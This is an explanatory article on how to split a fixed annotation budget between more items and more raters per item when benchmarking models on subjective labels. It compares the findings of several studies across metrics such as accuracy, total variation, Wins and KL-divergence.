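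The study's averaged p-value gives the word more support, because each run has new items and new ratings, much as a repeated study would. A design at the threshold produces a significant result in about three quarters of runs. For the 2,500 Toxicity comments with one rating each, the share is about 94 per cent. But the runs are all simulated, with the same population of raters and the same kind of items every time. In their follow-up on rater behaviour, Pandita and colleagues found that p-values rise when the simulation tracks individual raters across items, so the results also depend on how the raters are modelled.

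A significance test also accounts only for sampling error, the chance variation in which items and ratings a team draws. Pandita and Homan point out that it does not account for sampling bias. If all the comments come from one website, or all the raters from one country, a benchmark can produce the same winner every time and still give the wrong answer for other websites and countries. In July 2026, their list of future work still included collecting new data to check the predicted values of N and K.

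## Why majority-vote accuracy favours more items

For accuracy, three to five ratings per item are usually too many, not too few. In the simulations, one or two ratings on as many items as the budget allows usually separate the two models best. The formula for accuracy is

accuracy = (1/N) · Σ [model's vote on item i = raters' vote on item i],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two votes agree and 0 if they don't. With K = 1, the single answer counts as the vote.

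Pandita and colleagues write that the p-value for accuracy rises with K at every budget and on every dataset. The rise is steep up to about 40 ratings per item, then levels off at the larger budgets and continues at the smaller ones. However, the table shows an exception in their results. It lists the smallest of the nine budgets that met the study's threshold at a noise level of ε = 0.3, and the K with the lowest p-value at that budget. The last five rows come from the made-up distributions in which one answer dominates.

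| Simulated data | Possible answers | Budget | Best K | Items | Model A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.040 |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.055 |
| D3code | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 0.034 |
| JobsQ1 | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 0.104 |
| JobsQ3 | 12 | 500 | 100 | 5 | 0.595 |
| Made up | 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.050 |
| Made up | 3 | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 0.061 |
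| Made up | 4 | 1,000 | 4 | 250 | 0.089 |
| Made up | 5 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.138 |
| Made up | 12 | 1,000 | 80 | 12 | 0.436 |

The K of 2 for D3code means little. Its p-value is 0.037, and the fitted distribution implies about 0.039 for one rating per item.

### One comment with one rating or many

Suppose 90 per cent of people would call a comment toxic. Model A also labels it toxic 90 per cent of the time, but Model B does so only 63 per cent of the time. The study's noise produces this lower rate at ε = 0.3 if all of the noise goes to "not toxic".

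With one rating and one answer from each model, A matches the rater 82 per cent of the time, because both responses are "toxic" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both are "not toxic" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. B matches the rater about 60 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 0.37), so A leads by 22 percentage points.

With 100 ratings, the raters' majority vote is almost certain to be "toxic", and so is A's. B's vote is also "toxic" more than 99 per cent of the time, because 63 per cent is well above half. Both models are now scored as correct on the comment. B still understates the share of people who find it toxic by 27 points, but this no longer lowers its accuracy. Pandita and colleagues give much the same explanation for their result, which is that accuracy rises for both models as K grows, so B catches up.

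A's lead over B first grows slightly, to 25 points, as the number of ratings rises from one to five, because adding ratings to the vote removes some of the randomness before it starts to hide B's fault. The lead then falls to 18 points with 11 ratings and about nine with 25.

B does not catch up on every comment. If people split 55 to 45 in favour of "toxic", the same noise cuts the chance that a rating from B is "toxic" to 39 per cent. As ratings are added, B's majority vote becomes reliably wrong, while A's slowly becomes reliably right. With the values fitted to Toxicity, noise reverses the majority on about one comment in six, which is enough to make A's average lead grow with K. Pandita and colleagues report that the lead in accuracy grows with K on every dataset except JobsQ1. Even so, the benchmark gets worse at showing that lead as K grows.

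Catching up therefore can't be the main explanation for most of the datasets. Random variation in A's lead matters more, because it grows faster than the average lead. On the Toxicity data with 2,500 ratings, going from K = 1 to K = 250 roughly triples A's average lead, from 0.04 to about 0.12. But it leaves only ten comments in the benchmark, and the standard deviation of the lead rises from 0.013 to about 0.12, so the average lead falls from about three standard deviations to about one.

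Pandita and colleagues illustrate the effect with the same data and budget, by counting the simulated runs in which A scored strictly higher than B:

| Ratings per comment | Comments | Runs in which A led |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% |

The noise level behind these figures is unclear, because the chart's panels are labelled ε = 0.01 but its caption gives 0.2. Neither matches the figures. With the values fitted to Toxicity and one rating per comment, A should lead in about 54 per cent of runs at ε = 0.01 and in more than 98 per cent at 0.2. The same calculation gives 86 per cent at 0.1, so the chart probably shows ε = 0.1, which is a smaller gap between the models than in the main results.

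The last row also looks worse than it is, because with only ten comments the two models often get the same number right. By a rough calculation, about six runs in ten are ties, and B leads in only about one in seven. A still wins roughly two thirds of the runs that have a winner, though that is well below the 87 per cent or so it wins when the 2,500 ratings are spread one per comment.

### Two kinds of luck

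There is a simpler reason to prefer more items, and it applies to any score that averages over ratings. Part of the luck in a benchmark comes from which items are in it and part from which ratings those items happen to get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two for tests of language models, where the second kind of luck comes from the model's own varying answers. The same split works for human ratings:

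variance of the average score = V_items / N + V_ratings / (N·K).

V_items is the variance of the items' expected scores, and V_ratings is the average variance between ratings of the same item. Adding items reduces both terms, while adding ratings per item reduces only the second.

Now fix the budget at B = N·K ratings, so that N = B/K. The formula becomes

variance = (K · V_items + V_ratings) / B.

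The variance from sampling ratings depends only on the total number of ratings. For a fixed total, the variance from sampling items grows in proportion to K, the number of ratings per item. One rating per item therefore gives the lowest variance, unless the items are all alike, in which case K makes no difference.

Miller gives an example in which each answer scores 0 or 1 and the chance of scoring 1 varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. V_items is then 1/12 and V_ratings is 1/6. For a fixed set of questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller therefore recommends sampling a model repeatedly until the variance from the answers is small compared with the variance from the questions. That is sensible when the questions already exist and another answer costs little. With a fixed budget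 of human ratings, the same example supports the opposite advice, because two ratings per item raise the variance by a third and four double it.

The formula also covers a comparison of two models if each item's score is the difference between their scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same split to these paired differences. Here V_items measures how much model A's advantage varies from item to item. This is often smaller than the variation in either model's score, because models tend to score poorly on the same items. The smaller variation reduces the penalty for a high K but doesn't make a high K beneficial.

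The formula would be enough to answer the question if a model's score on an item were the share of raters who agreed with it, because the expected lead would then be the same at every K. But with a majority vote, more ratings per item can increase the lead, as five ratings did in the example above. It is harder to determine whether that increase can ever make up for having fewer items.

### A theorem about majority votes

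For questions with two possible answers, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that a fixed budget of ratings is better spent on more items than on more raters per item, given a large enough budget and two fairly mild assumptions. They compare two classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, such as two toxicity filters. Each filter gives one fixed answer per item. Each item has a correct label, and each rater gives that label with a probability q of more than one half. The benchmark takes a majority vote of K raters on each item, and the filter that agrees with more of these majority votes wins. Dorner and Hardt ask which K gives the better filter the best chance of winning.

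Only items on which the filters disagree can affect which one scores higher. On those items, a correct label gives the point to the filter that is right, and a wrong label gives it to the other. If each label is correct with probability q and label errors are unrelated to the filters' mistakes, a true lead of d becomes an expected benchmark lead of (2q − 1)·d. With q = 0.8, a true lead of 0.10 shrinks to an expected 0.06.

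A vote of three such raters is correct 89.6 per cent of the time, which raises the expected lead to about 0.079, or 1.32 times as much. But for the same money the benchmark has only a third as many items, which makes the random error in the average lead about √3 = 1.73 times as large. The error grows more than the lead, so voting makes the lead harder to distinguish from chance. This is true for any q, because a vote of three can never multiply the lead by more than 1.5. Dorner and Hardt prove more generally that a vote of K raters always multiplies the lead by less than √K.

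Combined with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, this gives an upper limit on the chance that the better filter fails to win, and the limit is lower for single labels. That comes close to proving that single labels are the better design but doesn't prove it, because the true chance could be far below either limit.

Dorner and Hardt close the gap with Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which such a chance shrinks as the number of items grows. Suppose that on a random item the better filter gains a point on the other with probability x and loses one with probability y, and that the two tie with probability z. The chance that it fails to win then shrinks roughly like

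(2√(xy) + z)^N.

The researchers first consider raters who guess at random. A majority vote of K guesses is no more accurate than one guess, so the single-label design's only advantage is that it has K times as many items, which makes its chance of failure shrink faster. They then show that this difference in speed grows as the raters become more accurate.

In one of Dorner and Hardt's examples, two filters are 75 and 85 per cent accurate, raters are right 75 per cent of the time, and the budget is 1,500 labels. Their formula, which holds for any number of items, limits the chance of failure to at most 0.3 per cent with single labels and 2.5 per cent with three labels per item. The difference matters more when a benchmark has to rank many models. They calculate that 1,500 single labels are enough to pick the best of more than 17 such models with 95 per cent confidence, compared with about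 three models when each item gets three labels.

Both assumptions concern the items on which the filters disagree. The first is that labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better filter gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. This could fail if the worse filter had trained on part of the test set and learned its labelling errors. The second is that when varying item difficulty makes votes less reliable, the loss does not fall disproportionately on items that only the worse filter gets right. The theorem also treats raters as independent and unlabelled items as free, and Dorner and Hardt say that their advice may not hold where finding new items is expensive.

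Dorner and Hardt's proof covers only sufficiently large budgets, so they checked smaller ones by computer. They calculated the probabilities for almost five billion combinations of settings, with one to 1,001 items and three to 11 labels per item. Under the theorem's assumptions, single labels never did worse, apart from differences of about one part in a trillion that were probably rounding errors. Even where the first assumption failed, single labels did better in two thirds of the combinations. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the theorem holds for every budget, but their April 2026 revision still has no proof. They did not test the theorem on real human ratings.

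The theorem in favour of one label per item is mostly consistent with the study by Pandita and colleagues, even though they recommend more than ten. The theorem is about accuracy, and for accuracy they also find that one or two ratings per item are best when there are two possible answers. Their case for more raters rests largely on other metrics, such as total variation, which compares the full spread of answers.

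Dorner and Hardt define the theorem's "correct label" as the answer that a majority of the whole population of raters would give, so it does not require an objective truth either. Even a question such as "Is this comment toxic?" therefore has a correct answer, and everyone in the minority counts as wrong. Someone who thinks the minority has a point will reject this definition, but that does not affect the mathematics.

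Dorner and Hardt's filters give one answer per item, so K affects only the gold labels, whereas both models in the Google study also answer K times and vote. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to the Google study, and the two results agree for separate reasons. That agreement may also be fragile, because when Pandita and colleagues resampled real ratings for their follow-up, the best K for accuracy stayed at 1 on Toxicity but was 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code.

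### When there are many possible answers

The clearest exception in the original study is JobsQ3, where the most common answer gets only about 27 per cent of the ratings. With one rating per tweet, even the perfect model A usually fails to match the rater. By a rough calculation, with one rating on each of 500 tweets, A would lead by about 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

With 100 raters per item, the majority vote nearly always picks the most common answer. A's vote does too, but B's usually doesn't, because noise of ε = 0.3 cuts the leading answer's share from 27 to about 19 per cent and goes mostly to one other answer, which often overtakes it. A large number of raters per item (K) therefore raises A's lead over B from a barely visible one to 0.595.

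The opposite happens with JobsQ1, where about 71 per cent of people give the leading answer and the same noise almost never changes which answer leads. With enough ratings, both models get nearly every tweet right, so B catches up with the other model.

The JobsQ3 result rests on a poor fit and only five tweets, but the made-up distributions follow the same pattern. As the number of possible answers rises from two to twelve, the leading answer's average share falls from 77 to 23 per cent and the best K rises from 1 to 80. The number of answers probably matters less than how far ahead the leading one is. JobsQ1 and one of the made-up sets both have five possible answers, but the best K is 1 for the set whose leading answer has 71 per cent and 10 for the set whose leading answer has 45 per cent.

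Dorner and Hardt left open the problem of questions with more than two answers. They thought plurality votes could conceivably provide enough extra information there to make several labels per item competitive, and the simulations suggest they were right not to rule this out.

### Contested items

Accuracy can also favour a model that misjudges contested items. Suppose 55 per cent of people call a comment toxic. One filter estimates the share at 95 per cent and another at 48. With enough ratings, only the first filter matches the majority, although its estimate is 40 points off and the other's is seven.

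The problem remains with one rating per item. On the comment that 90 per cent of people call toxic, model A matches a random rater 82 per cent of the time. A cruder model that always says "toxic" would match 90 per cent of the time. Model A would therefore score lower on accuracy, even though it reproduces the full range of human opinion and the cruder model ignores disagreement. The study did not test the cruder model.

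Changing K can even change which filter wins. Suppose only the first filter agrees with the majority on 6 per cent of comments, where people split 60 to 40, and only the second agrees with it on another 4 per cent, where people split 90 to 10. The first filter matches the majority more often. But with one rating per comment its expected lead is 0.2 × 0.06 − 0.8 × 0.04 = −0.02, so the second filter wins, and adding comments only makes that result more certain. The first filter's expected lead becomes positive only when each comment has about 23 raters.

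This example breaks Dorner and Hardt's first assumption, because the labels are least reliable where the better filter has its advantage. The example is plausible, since a filter may be better because it handles difficult comments. Comparing the filters on single ratings still correctly shows which one agrees more often with a randomly chosen person, while comparing them on a large vote shows which one agrees more often with the majority. A benchmark builder who reports "accuracy" has to decide which of the two they mean.

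Dorner and Hardt recommend single labels for benchmarks that reduce a model's performance, "for better or worse", to its accuracy. They do not claim that accuracy is the right thing to measure. They cite the 2015 article in which Aroyo and Welty called it a myth that one label is enough, and they agree with it when the aim is to understand raters' opinions in detail.

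## Why measuring the spread of opinion needs more raters

A benchmark can also score a model on how closely its answers match the spread of opinion. On the comment that 55 per cent of people call toxic, the filter that estimates 48 per cent would score higher than the one that estimates 95. Pandita and colleagues tested three metrics that work this way, and they base their case for more than ten raters per item mostly on those metrics.

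Total variation (TV) adds up the gaps between the model's shares and the raters' shares, answer by answer, and averages the totals over items:

TV = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₘ |model's share of answer m on item i − raters' share of answer m on item i|.

A TV score of 0 means that the model and the raters gave each answer in the same proportion, and 2 means that they never gave the same answer. For the two filters, TV is 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14 and 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. These figures use the shares in the whole population, which nobody knows. A benchmark must estimate them from only K ratings per item, and each model in the study also gives only K answers per item.

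### Why a perfect model doesn't score zero

Suppose people split evenly over whether a comment is toxic. Model A also labels it toxic half the time, while model B does so 65 per cent of the time. Model A's true TV score is 0 and model B's is 0.30.

With one rating and one answer from each model, a model scores 0 if it matches the rater and 2 if it doesn't. A matches half the time. So does B, because a rater who is equally likely to say either thing agrees with any answer half the time. Both models average 1.0, and no number of such comments could tell them apart. More ratings per comment separate them:

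| Ratings per comment | Model A's average TV | Model B's average TV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

A is perfect but still scores 0.35 with ten ratings, because two panels of ten from the same population rarely split the same way. If six people on one panel say "toxic" and four on the other do, TV is 0.4. Because A's true gap is zero, chance can only raise its measured gap. Chance can raise or lower B's, so B's score contains less noise, and almost none with 100 ratings.

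The noise shrinks slowly as ratings are added. Han, Jiao and Weissman's *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss* (2014) gives an upper limit of √((M − 1)/K) on the average gap between sampled shares and true ones, for M possible answers and K ratings. Halving the noise therefore takes about four times as many ratings. With twelve possible answers, the limit is 3.3 times as high as with two.

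With a fixed total number of ratings, raising K means rating fewer comments, but here the extra ratings per comment more than make up for that. With 2,500 ratings of comments like this one, A's average lead is about two standard deviations at five ratings per comment, three at ten and nearly six at 100. The example exaggerates the benefit of a high K, though, because all the comments are alike, so no information is lost by dropping some of them.

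An even split is also the worst case for single ratings. If a share p of people call a comment toxic and B does so with probability q, the probability that A, the perfect model, matches a single rater is higher than B's by (p − q)·(2p − 1). This difference is zero for an even split and 0.22 for the earlier comment with p = 0.9 and q = 0.63. It is negative if 70 per cent of people call a comment toxic and noise pushes B to 80 per cent, so B then matches a single rater more often than A does. With one rating per item, B's errors towards the majority therefore offset some of its errors in the other direction, whereas with many ratings both kinds of error increase TV.

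Some of the noise comes from sampling the models' answers and is easy to remove. If A and B reported their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.65 directly, they would score about 0.25 and 0.36 against ten raters, a gap as wide as the table's for 25 raters and 25 sampled answers. A better formula can help too. In *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance*, Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) built estimators that do about as well with n samples as the simple formula does with n·ln n. Their result is for questions with very many possible answers, so the gain with two or three is probably small.

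### Wins

Wins counts the items on which one model is closer to the raters than the other, with TV as the measure of closeness:

Wins for A = (1/N) · Σᵢ [A's TV on item i < B's TV on item i],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true. If five of ten raters say "toxic" and the models say it six and seven times, A scores 0.2, B scores 0.4, and A wins the item. A would also have won if B had said "toxic" all ten times. The size of the difference doesn't matter.

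On the evenly split comment, A and B each win 25 per cent of the time with one rating, and the rest are ties. With ten ratings, A wins about 47 per cent of the time and B about 32. With 100, A wins about 87 per cent of the time and B about 11. After that, extra ratings can add little because A already wins nearly every comment, and the money is better spent on more comments. Wins should therefore work best with a moderate number of raters.

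With one rating per item, accuracy, TV and Wins are the same test, because a model either matches the rater or doesn't, and all three metrics count the matches. So on the Toxicity data, where accuracy and Wins both do best with one rating per comment, they give the same lead and p-value.

### KL-divergence and missing answers

KL-divergence compares shares by their ratio:

KL = Σₘ (raters' share of m) · ln(raters' share of m / model's share of m),

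averaged over items. For the evenly split comment, B's true score is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.65) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.35) = 0.047. A model that says "toxic" 95 per cent of the time would score 0.83. Its TV is three times B's, but its KL-divergence is almost 18 times B's, because the metric is severe on models that nearly rule out an answer people give.

If a model never gives an answer that some rater gave, the formula divides by zero and the score is infinite. This happens easily by chance. On a comment that 90 per cent of people call toxic, all ten answers from the perfect model A are "toxic" 35 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten raters says "not toxic" 65 per cent of the time. A's score is therefore infinite on about 23 per cent of such comments.

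The usual fix, described in *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016), is to add a constant to the model's count for every answer before calculating the shares. The constant chosen can determine the result. Suppose nine of ten raters answer "toxic" and the model gives that answer all ten times. Adding 1 to each count gives a score of 0.002, while replacing the zero share with a trillionth gives 2.4, about 50 times B's true score on the split comment.

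The study seems to have replaced zero probabilities with a value close to a trillionth. On JobsQ1, with one rating per tweet, model A leads by 2.864 in KL-divergence and by 0.104 in accuracy. With one rating, KL-divergence is the share of mismatches times a fixed penalty, so dividing the first lead by the second gives a penalty of about 27.5. A value of one trillionth would give a penalty of ln(10¹²), or 27.6. A single missing answer can therefore outweigh everything else in the score until K is large enough to make missing answers rare.

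More ratings can't solve the problem completely. Bu and colleagues proved that no method of estimating KL-divergence from samples is reliable for every pair of distributions. For example, a model that outputs "not toxic" once in a thousand times and one that outputs it once in a million will usually both output only "toxic" in 100 samples. If the population is evenly split, their true KL-divergences are 2.8 and 6.2.

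When a model reports probabilities, cross-entropy can compare them with the spread of opinion using only one rating per item. It scores each rating by −ln of the probability the model gave to that answer. On the split comment, A averages 0.693 and B averages 0.740, and the difference of 0.047 is B's true KL-divergence. With one rating on each of 2,500 such comments, A's lead would be about 7.6 standard deviations, more than TV achieves with 100 ratings on each of 25 comments.

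It takes many raters to learn how people divide over a particular comment. But with a suitable metric, one rating per comment can be enough to show which of two models better predicts those divisions across a whole benchmark. Korn and Welty therefore go too far when they write that more raters are "the only way" to capture the total variation of opinion. Their study did not test such a metric, because its simulated models give answers rather than probabilities.

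### How the metrics behaved as K rose

At the study's larger noise levels (ε of 0.2 and above), p-values for TV generally fell as K rose. At ε = 0.1 they rose steeply until K = 10, then fell. The chart that showed accuracy deteriorating with K, which probably uses ε = 0.1, has the same pattern for TV. With 2,500 ratings, A had the better TV in 86 per cent of runs with one rating per comment, 77 per cent with ten or 25, 82 per cent with 100 and 87 per cent with 250, though the last figure comes from only ten comments. When two models are close, going from one rater per comment to ten on the same budget may make a benchmark worse, even for TV.

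The Wins metric worked best with a middle range of 20 to 80 ratings per item on DICES, D3code and JobsQ3, and with one rating per item on the other two real datasets.

KL-divergence gave erratic p-values. They fell between two and five ratings, then rose and formed a double peak before about 40 ratings. After that they kept falling until they settled near 300 ratings. Missing answers probably explain much of this. On the comment with a 90–10 split, the chance that model A omits an answer some rater gave peaks at 25 per cent, at about seven ratings. It drops to 11 per cent at 20 ratings and below 2 per cent at 40. For rarer answers, the chance peaks at a higher number of ratings.

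The table covers the two Jobs datasets and the made-up distributions in which one answer dominates. For each, it gives the K with the lowest p-value at the smallest budget that met the study's threshold.

| Simulated data | Possible answers | TV | Wins | KL-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobsQ1 | 5 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| JobsQ3 | 12 | 240 | 80 | 500 |
| Made up | 2 | 80 | 1 | 140 |
| Made up | 3 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
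| Made up | 4 | 120 | 40 | 240 |
| Made up | 5 | 100 | 40 | 240 |
| Made up | 12 | 240 | 60 | 460 |

TV's best K was never below 40, and on Toxicity, DICES and D3code it was between 80 and 140. But none of the TV designs in the table has more than six items, and four of the KL-divergence designs have only one or two. The study's test ignores most of the variation that comes from which items happen to be in the benchmark, so it favours designs with few items and many raters. The direction of the result makes sense, since the noise in TV does fall as K rises, but the exact numbers are not very reliable. When the same team resampled real ratings for its follow-up, the best K for an equivalent distance was 40 to 100 on DICES and D3code but only 9 to 20 on Toxicity.

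### Ratings on a numerical scale

TV ignores the order of the answers. If every rater calls a comment "not at all toxic", a model that always says "slightly toxic" and one that always says "extremely toxic" both get the worst score, 2. Earth mover's distance takes order into account by measuring what share of the ratings would have to move, and how far, for the model's distribution to match the raters'. On a five-point scale, it would be 1 for the model that says "slightly toxic" and 4 for the one that says "extremely toxic".

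*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a shared task on learning from disagreement whose organisers chose their metrics along these lines. They used earth mover's distance for datasets with ordered scales and the same sum of gaps as TV for the others, whereas previous editions had used cross-entropy.

Homan and colleagues' companion study examined numerical scores using earth mover's distance, mean absolute error and a version of Wins. Mean absolute error is the gap between the model's average score and the raters' average score on each item, averaged over all items, so it measures the centre of opinion and not the spread. If half the raters give a comment 0 and half give it 1, a model that always answers 0.5 has a mean absolute error of 0 but an earth mover's distance of 0.5.

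Mean absolute error still improves with more raters, for the same reason as TV. In the simulated Toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1, ratings of the same comment have a typical standard deviation of about 0.2. The average ratings from two panels of five therefore differ by about 0.10 by chance, compared with about 0.02 for two panels of 100. At ε = 0.1, model B's mean rating of a comment is off by 0.05 on average, so the chance differences between panels of five mostly hide its errors.

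Homan and colleagues found that on a fixed budget, p-values for both distances fell as the number of raters per item rose, and they suggest using as many as 100. They also report that a benchmark with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item to reach significance on mean absolute error. That requires 25,000 ratings, which they say test sets rarely have.

The number of ratings needed depends heavily on how different the models are. For the Toxicity scores, the smallest sufficient budget for mean absolute error fell from 10,000 ratings at ε = 0.05 to 500 at ε = 0.2, and the best K fell from 100 to 50. These noise levels can't be compared with those in *Forest vs Tree*, because ε here is the largest amount by which the simulator shifts an item's average score.

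For Wins, the paper's discussion recommends the opposite, collecting more items and fewer ratings per item, because small changes in the scores seldom change the winner. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A still wins after new ratings raise its error to 0.11.

The appendix only partly supports this. At ε = 0.1, the best K for Wins was 100 on six of the seven datasets, the same as for mean absolute error. At ε = 0.2, it ranged from 1 to 50, and was lower than for mean absolute error on five datasets and equal on the other two. Wins seems to need fewer raters than the distances when the models are far apart. When the models are close, which one wins an item is mostly chance until many people have rated it.

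The categorical study fits this reading better than it fits the advice. Wins did best there at 20 to 80 ratings per item on three real datasets, which is fewer than TV needed but far more than three to five. The advice to use more items for Wins is right when comparing Wins with the distance metrics, but misleading for a team choosing between five raters and 50.

### Opinion or error

TV and KL-divergence give the best score to a model that reproduces raters' answers, mistakes included. Suppose a comment quotes a slur in order to condemn it, and 10 per cent of raters miss the quotation marks and call it toxic. A model that always gets the comment right has a TV of 0.20, and one that misreads it as often as people do has a TV of 0. Adding raters only makes it more certain that the benchmark will rank the second model higher. Accuracy gives the first model the higher score at any K. On questions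 like this, measuring the spread is a mistake, so buying more ratings to measure it well wastes money.

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that datasets should preserve human label variation, Plank's term for legitimate disagreement, as an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of the title), whether or not doing so improves a model. They focus mainly on the data that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. They cite an analysis of two such datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error.

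They also address the objection that a system often has to make one decision. A court issues one binding ruling but still records the dissenting opinions. This matters in practice for safety benchmarks, because a company might want to block a chatbot's reply if 30 per cent of people find it dangerous, and a majority vote would not show that minority.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find out which position applies to a given benchmark, since neither covers them all. In its model, a rater's label can differ from other raters' because the item is hard, because the rater tends to be strict or careless, or because of a momentary lapse. For subjective questions, the model adds a term for the rater's own stable interpretation of the item. In one of the paper's examples, one rater always calls the sentence "You're being ridiculous" offensive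 and another never does, and neither is making an error by their own standard.

Their test has raters judge whether one another's labels are valid. If all the raters have trouble with the same items, they probably share one standard and some items are hard. If certain pairs of raters keep accepting each other's labels and rejecting other raters' labels, the group probably has several standards.

Chew and colleagues also analysed 500 items on whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled the items, explained their answers, and judged all the labels again two months later without knowing whose they were. When an error was defined as a departure from the consensus, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 in the statistical model) than between annotators (0.30). When it was defined as a label that its own author later rejected, errors varied far more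 between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Four people are too few to measure differences between people well, but the same labels gave opposite results under the two definitions, so a benchmark builder can't tell from the data alone how much of the disagreement is error.

Raising K, the number of ratings per item, doesn't show whether raters disagree with each other or are individually unsure. If 30 per cent of ratings call a comment offensive, 30 per cent of people may firmly believe it is, or everybody may be unsure and call it offensive three times in ten. The expected shares and the TV score are the same in both cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish them, but *Forest vs Tree* counts only the number of ratings and treats all the variation between them as opinion for a model to match.

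Benchmark builders can also remove some of the error before they measure the spread. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) built a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to discard noisy labels and keep disagreements that follow group lines. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining ratings. They designed it for training data, and it depends on knowing which backgrounds matter. It could discard an unusual opinion as noise if no recorded group shares it.

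Matching the spread of opinion seems the right goal when the question has no factual answer and somebody will use the share of raters who chose each answer, for instance to set how offensive a comment must be before a filter removes it. It makes less sense for a filter that only decides whether to remove a comment. If raters split evenly on a comment, a filter that removed it at random half the time would have a perfect TV score in the long run, but it would sometimes remove one person's comment and keep another person's identical one.

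The measured spread of opinion also has to reflect the people the system will serve. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey and recommend recruiting raters by quota from that population.

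## What a budget of 1,000 ratings can show

Korn and Welty write in their blog post that "a modest budget of around 1,000 total annotations" can give highly reproducible results. The figure comes from the study's main results table, where the noise level ε is 0.3. For each dataset and metric, Pandita and colleagues give the smallest sufficient budget and the number of ratings per item (K) with the lowest p-value at that budget. The paper does not list the number of items, but it equals the budget divided by K. Each cell below shows the budget, followed by items × ratings per item.

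| Dataset | Accuracy | TV | Wins | KL-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (2,500 × 1) | 1,000 (8 × 120) | 2,500 (2,500 × 1) | 1,000 (5 × 200) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1,000 × 1) | 500 (6 × 80) | 1,000 (50 × 20) | 1,000 (3 × 300) |
| D3code | 2,500 (1,250 × 2) | 1,000 (7 × 140) | 2,500 (41 × 60) | 1,000 (10 × 100) |
| JobsQ1 | 250 (250 × 1) | 250 (6 × 40) | 250 (250 × 1) | 250 (250 × 1) |
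| JobsQ3 | 500 (5 × 100) | 250 (1 × 240) | 500 (6 × 80) | 500 (1 × 500) |

Sixteen of the 20 budgets are 1,000 ratings or fewer. The other four are for accuracy and Wins on Toxicity and D3code, the two datasets with only two possible answers. According to the abstract, every dataset needs 1,000 ratings or fewer "on at least one metric", which matches the table. But a team that cares about accuracy can't switch to TV just because TV needs fewer ratings.

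The difference between the metrics is also smaller than it looks, because the study tested no budget between 1,000 and 2,500 ratings. For accuracy with one rating per item, the published settings imply that about 1,300 ratings would be enough on Toxicity and about 2,200 on D3code. TV needs between 500 and 1,000 ratings on both datasets.

These budgets are large enough to show that model A's lead is not due to chance. Choosing the better model takes fewer ratings. At the study's threshold, A scores higher than B in about 99 per cent of runs. With half as many ratings, A would still score higher in about 95 per cent. For accuracy on Toxicity, half the budget is roughly 650 comments with one rating each.

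Korn and Welty also warn that the wrong balance between items and raters can make conclusions unreliable even on a larger budget. For accuracy on Toxicity, for example, a benchmark with 250 ratings per comment would need roughly 10,000 ratings in total to match one with 1,300 comments rated once each.

### Whether five raters are too few

The best K is above ten in 13 of the 20 cells: all five for TV, four for KL-divergence, three for Wins and one for accuracy. Without the two Jobs questions, whose simulated tweets are nearly identical, the count is eight of 12. Some of the low-K cells are duplicates, because accuracy and Wins are the same test when each item has one rating, and KL-divergence is in effect the same test too. If each test is counted once, the best K is above ten in 13 of 17 cells, which is a clear majority but not "almost always".

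In the abstract, "almost always" refers only to the design that needs the fewest ratings for each dataset when any metric can be chosen. The phrase is fair in that sense, because TV needs the fewest ratings on all five datasets, alone or tied with another metric, and its best K is never below 40. Only JobsQ1 is a partial exception, since one rating per item does equally well there on the other three metrics. The claim mostly reflects that TV needs few ratings in total in these simulations and works best with many raters per item. It is not a reason for a team that uses accuracy to recruit more people.

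The table also doesn't show that five raters are too few. It gives the K with the lowest p-value, not the smallest K that meets the threshold, and several values of K may meet it at the same budget. For accuracy, five ratings on each of 500 items meet the threshold, since the published settings imply a p-value of about 0.04 on both Toxicity and D3code. Single ratings give a lower p-value on Toxicity (0.012) and about the same p-value on D3code.

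The results for TV support the study's advice more strongly. With 1,000 ratings and five raters per comment, the test narrowly misses the threshold on Toxicity. It misses by more on D3code, where the p-value is about 0.1 and passing would take about 1,800 ratings. With 140 raters per comment, passing on D3code takes between 500 and 1,000 ratings, so using five requires about 1.8 to 3.6 times as many.

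The p-value curves do not suggest a threshold at ten either. Pandita and colleagues describe an "elbow" in the curves for TV, after which extra raters add less, but the best K for TV ranges from 40 to 240 across the datasets.

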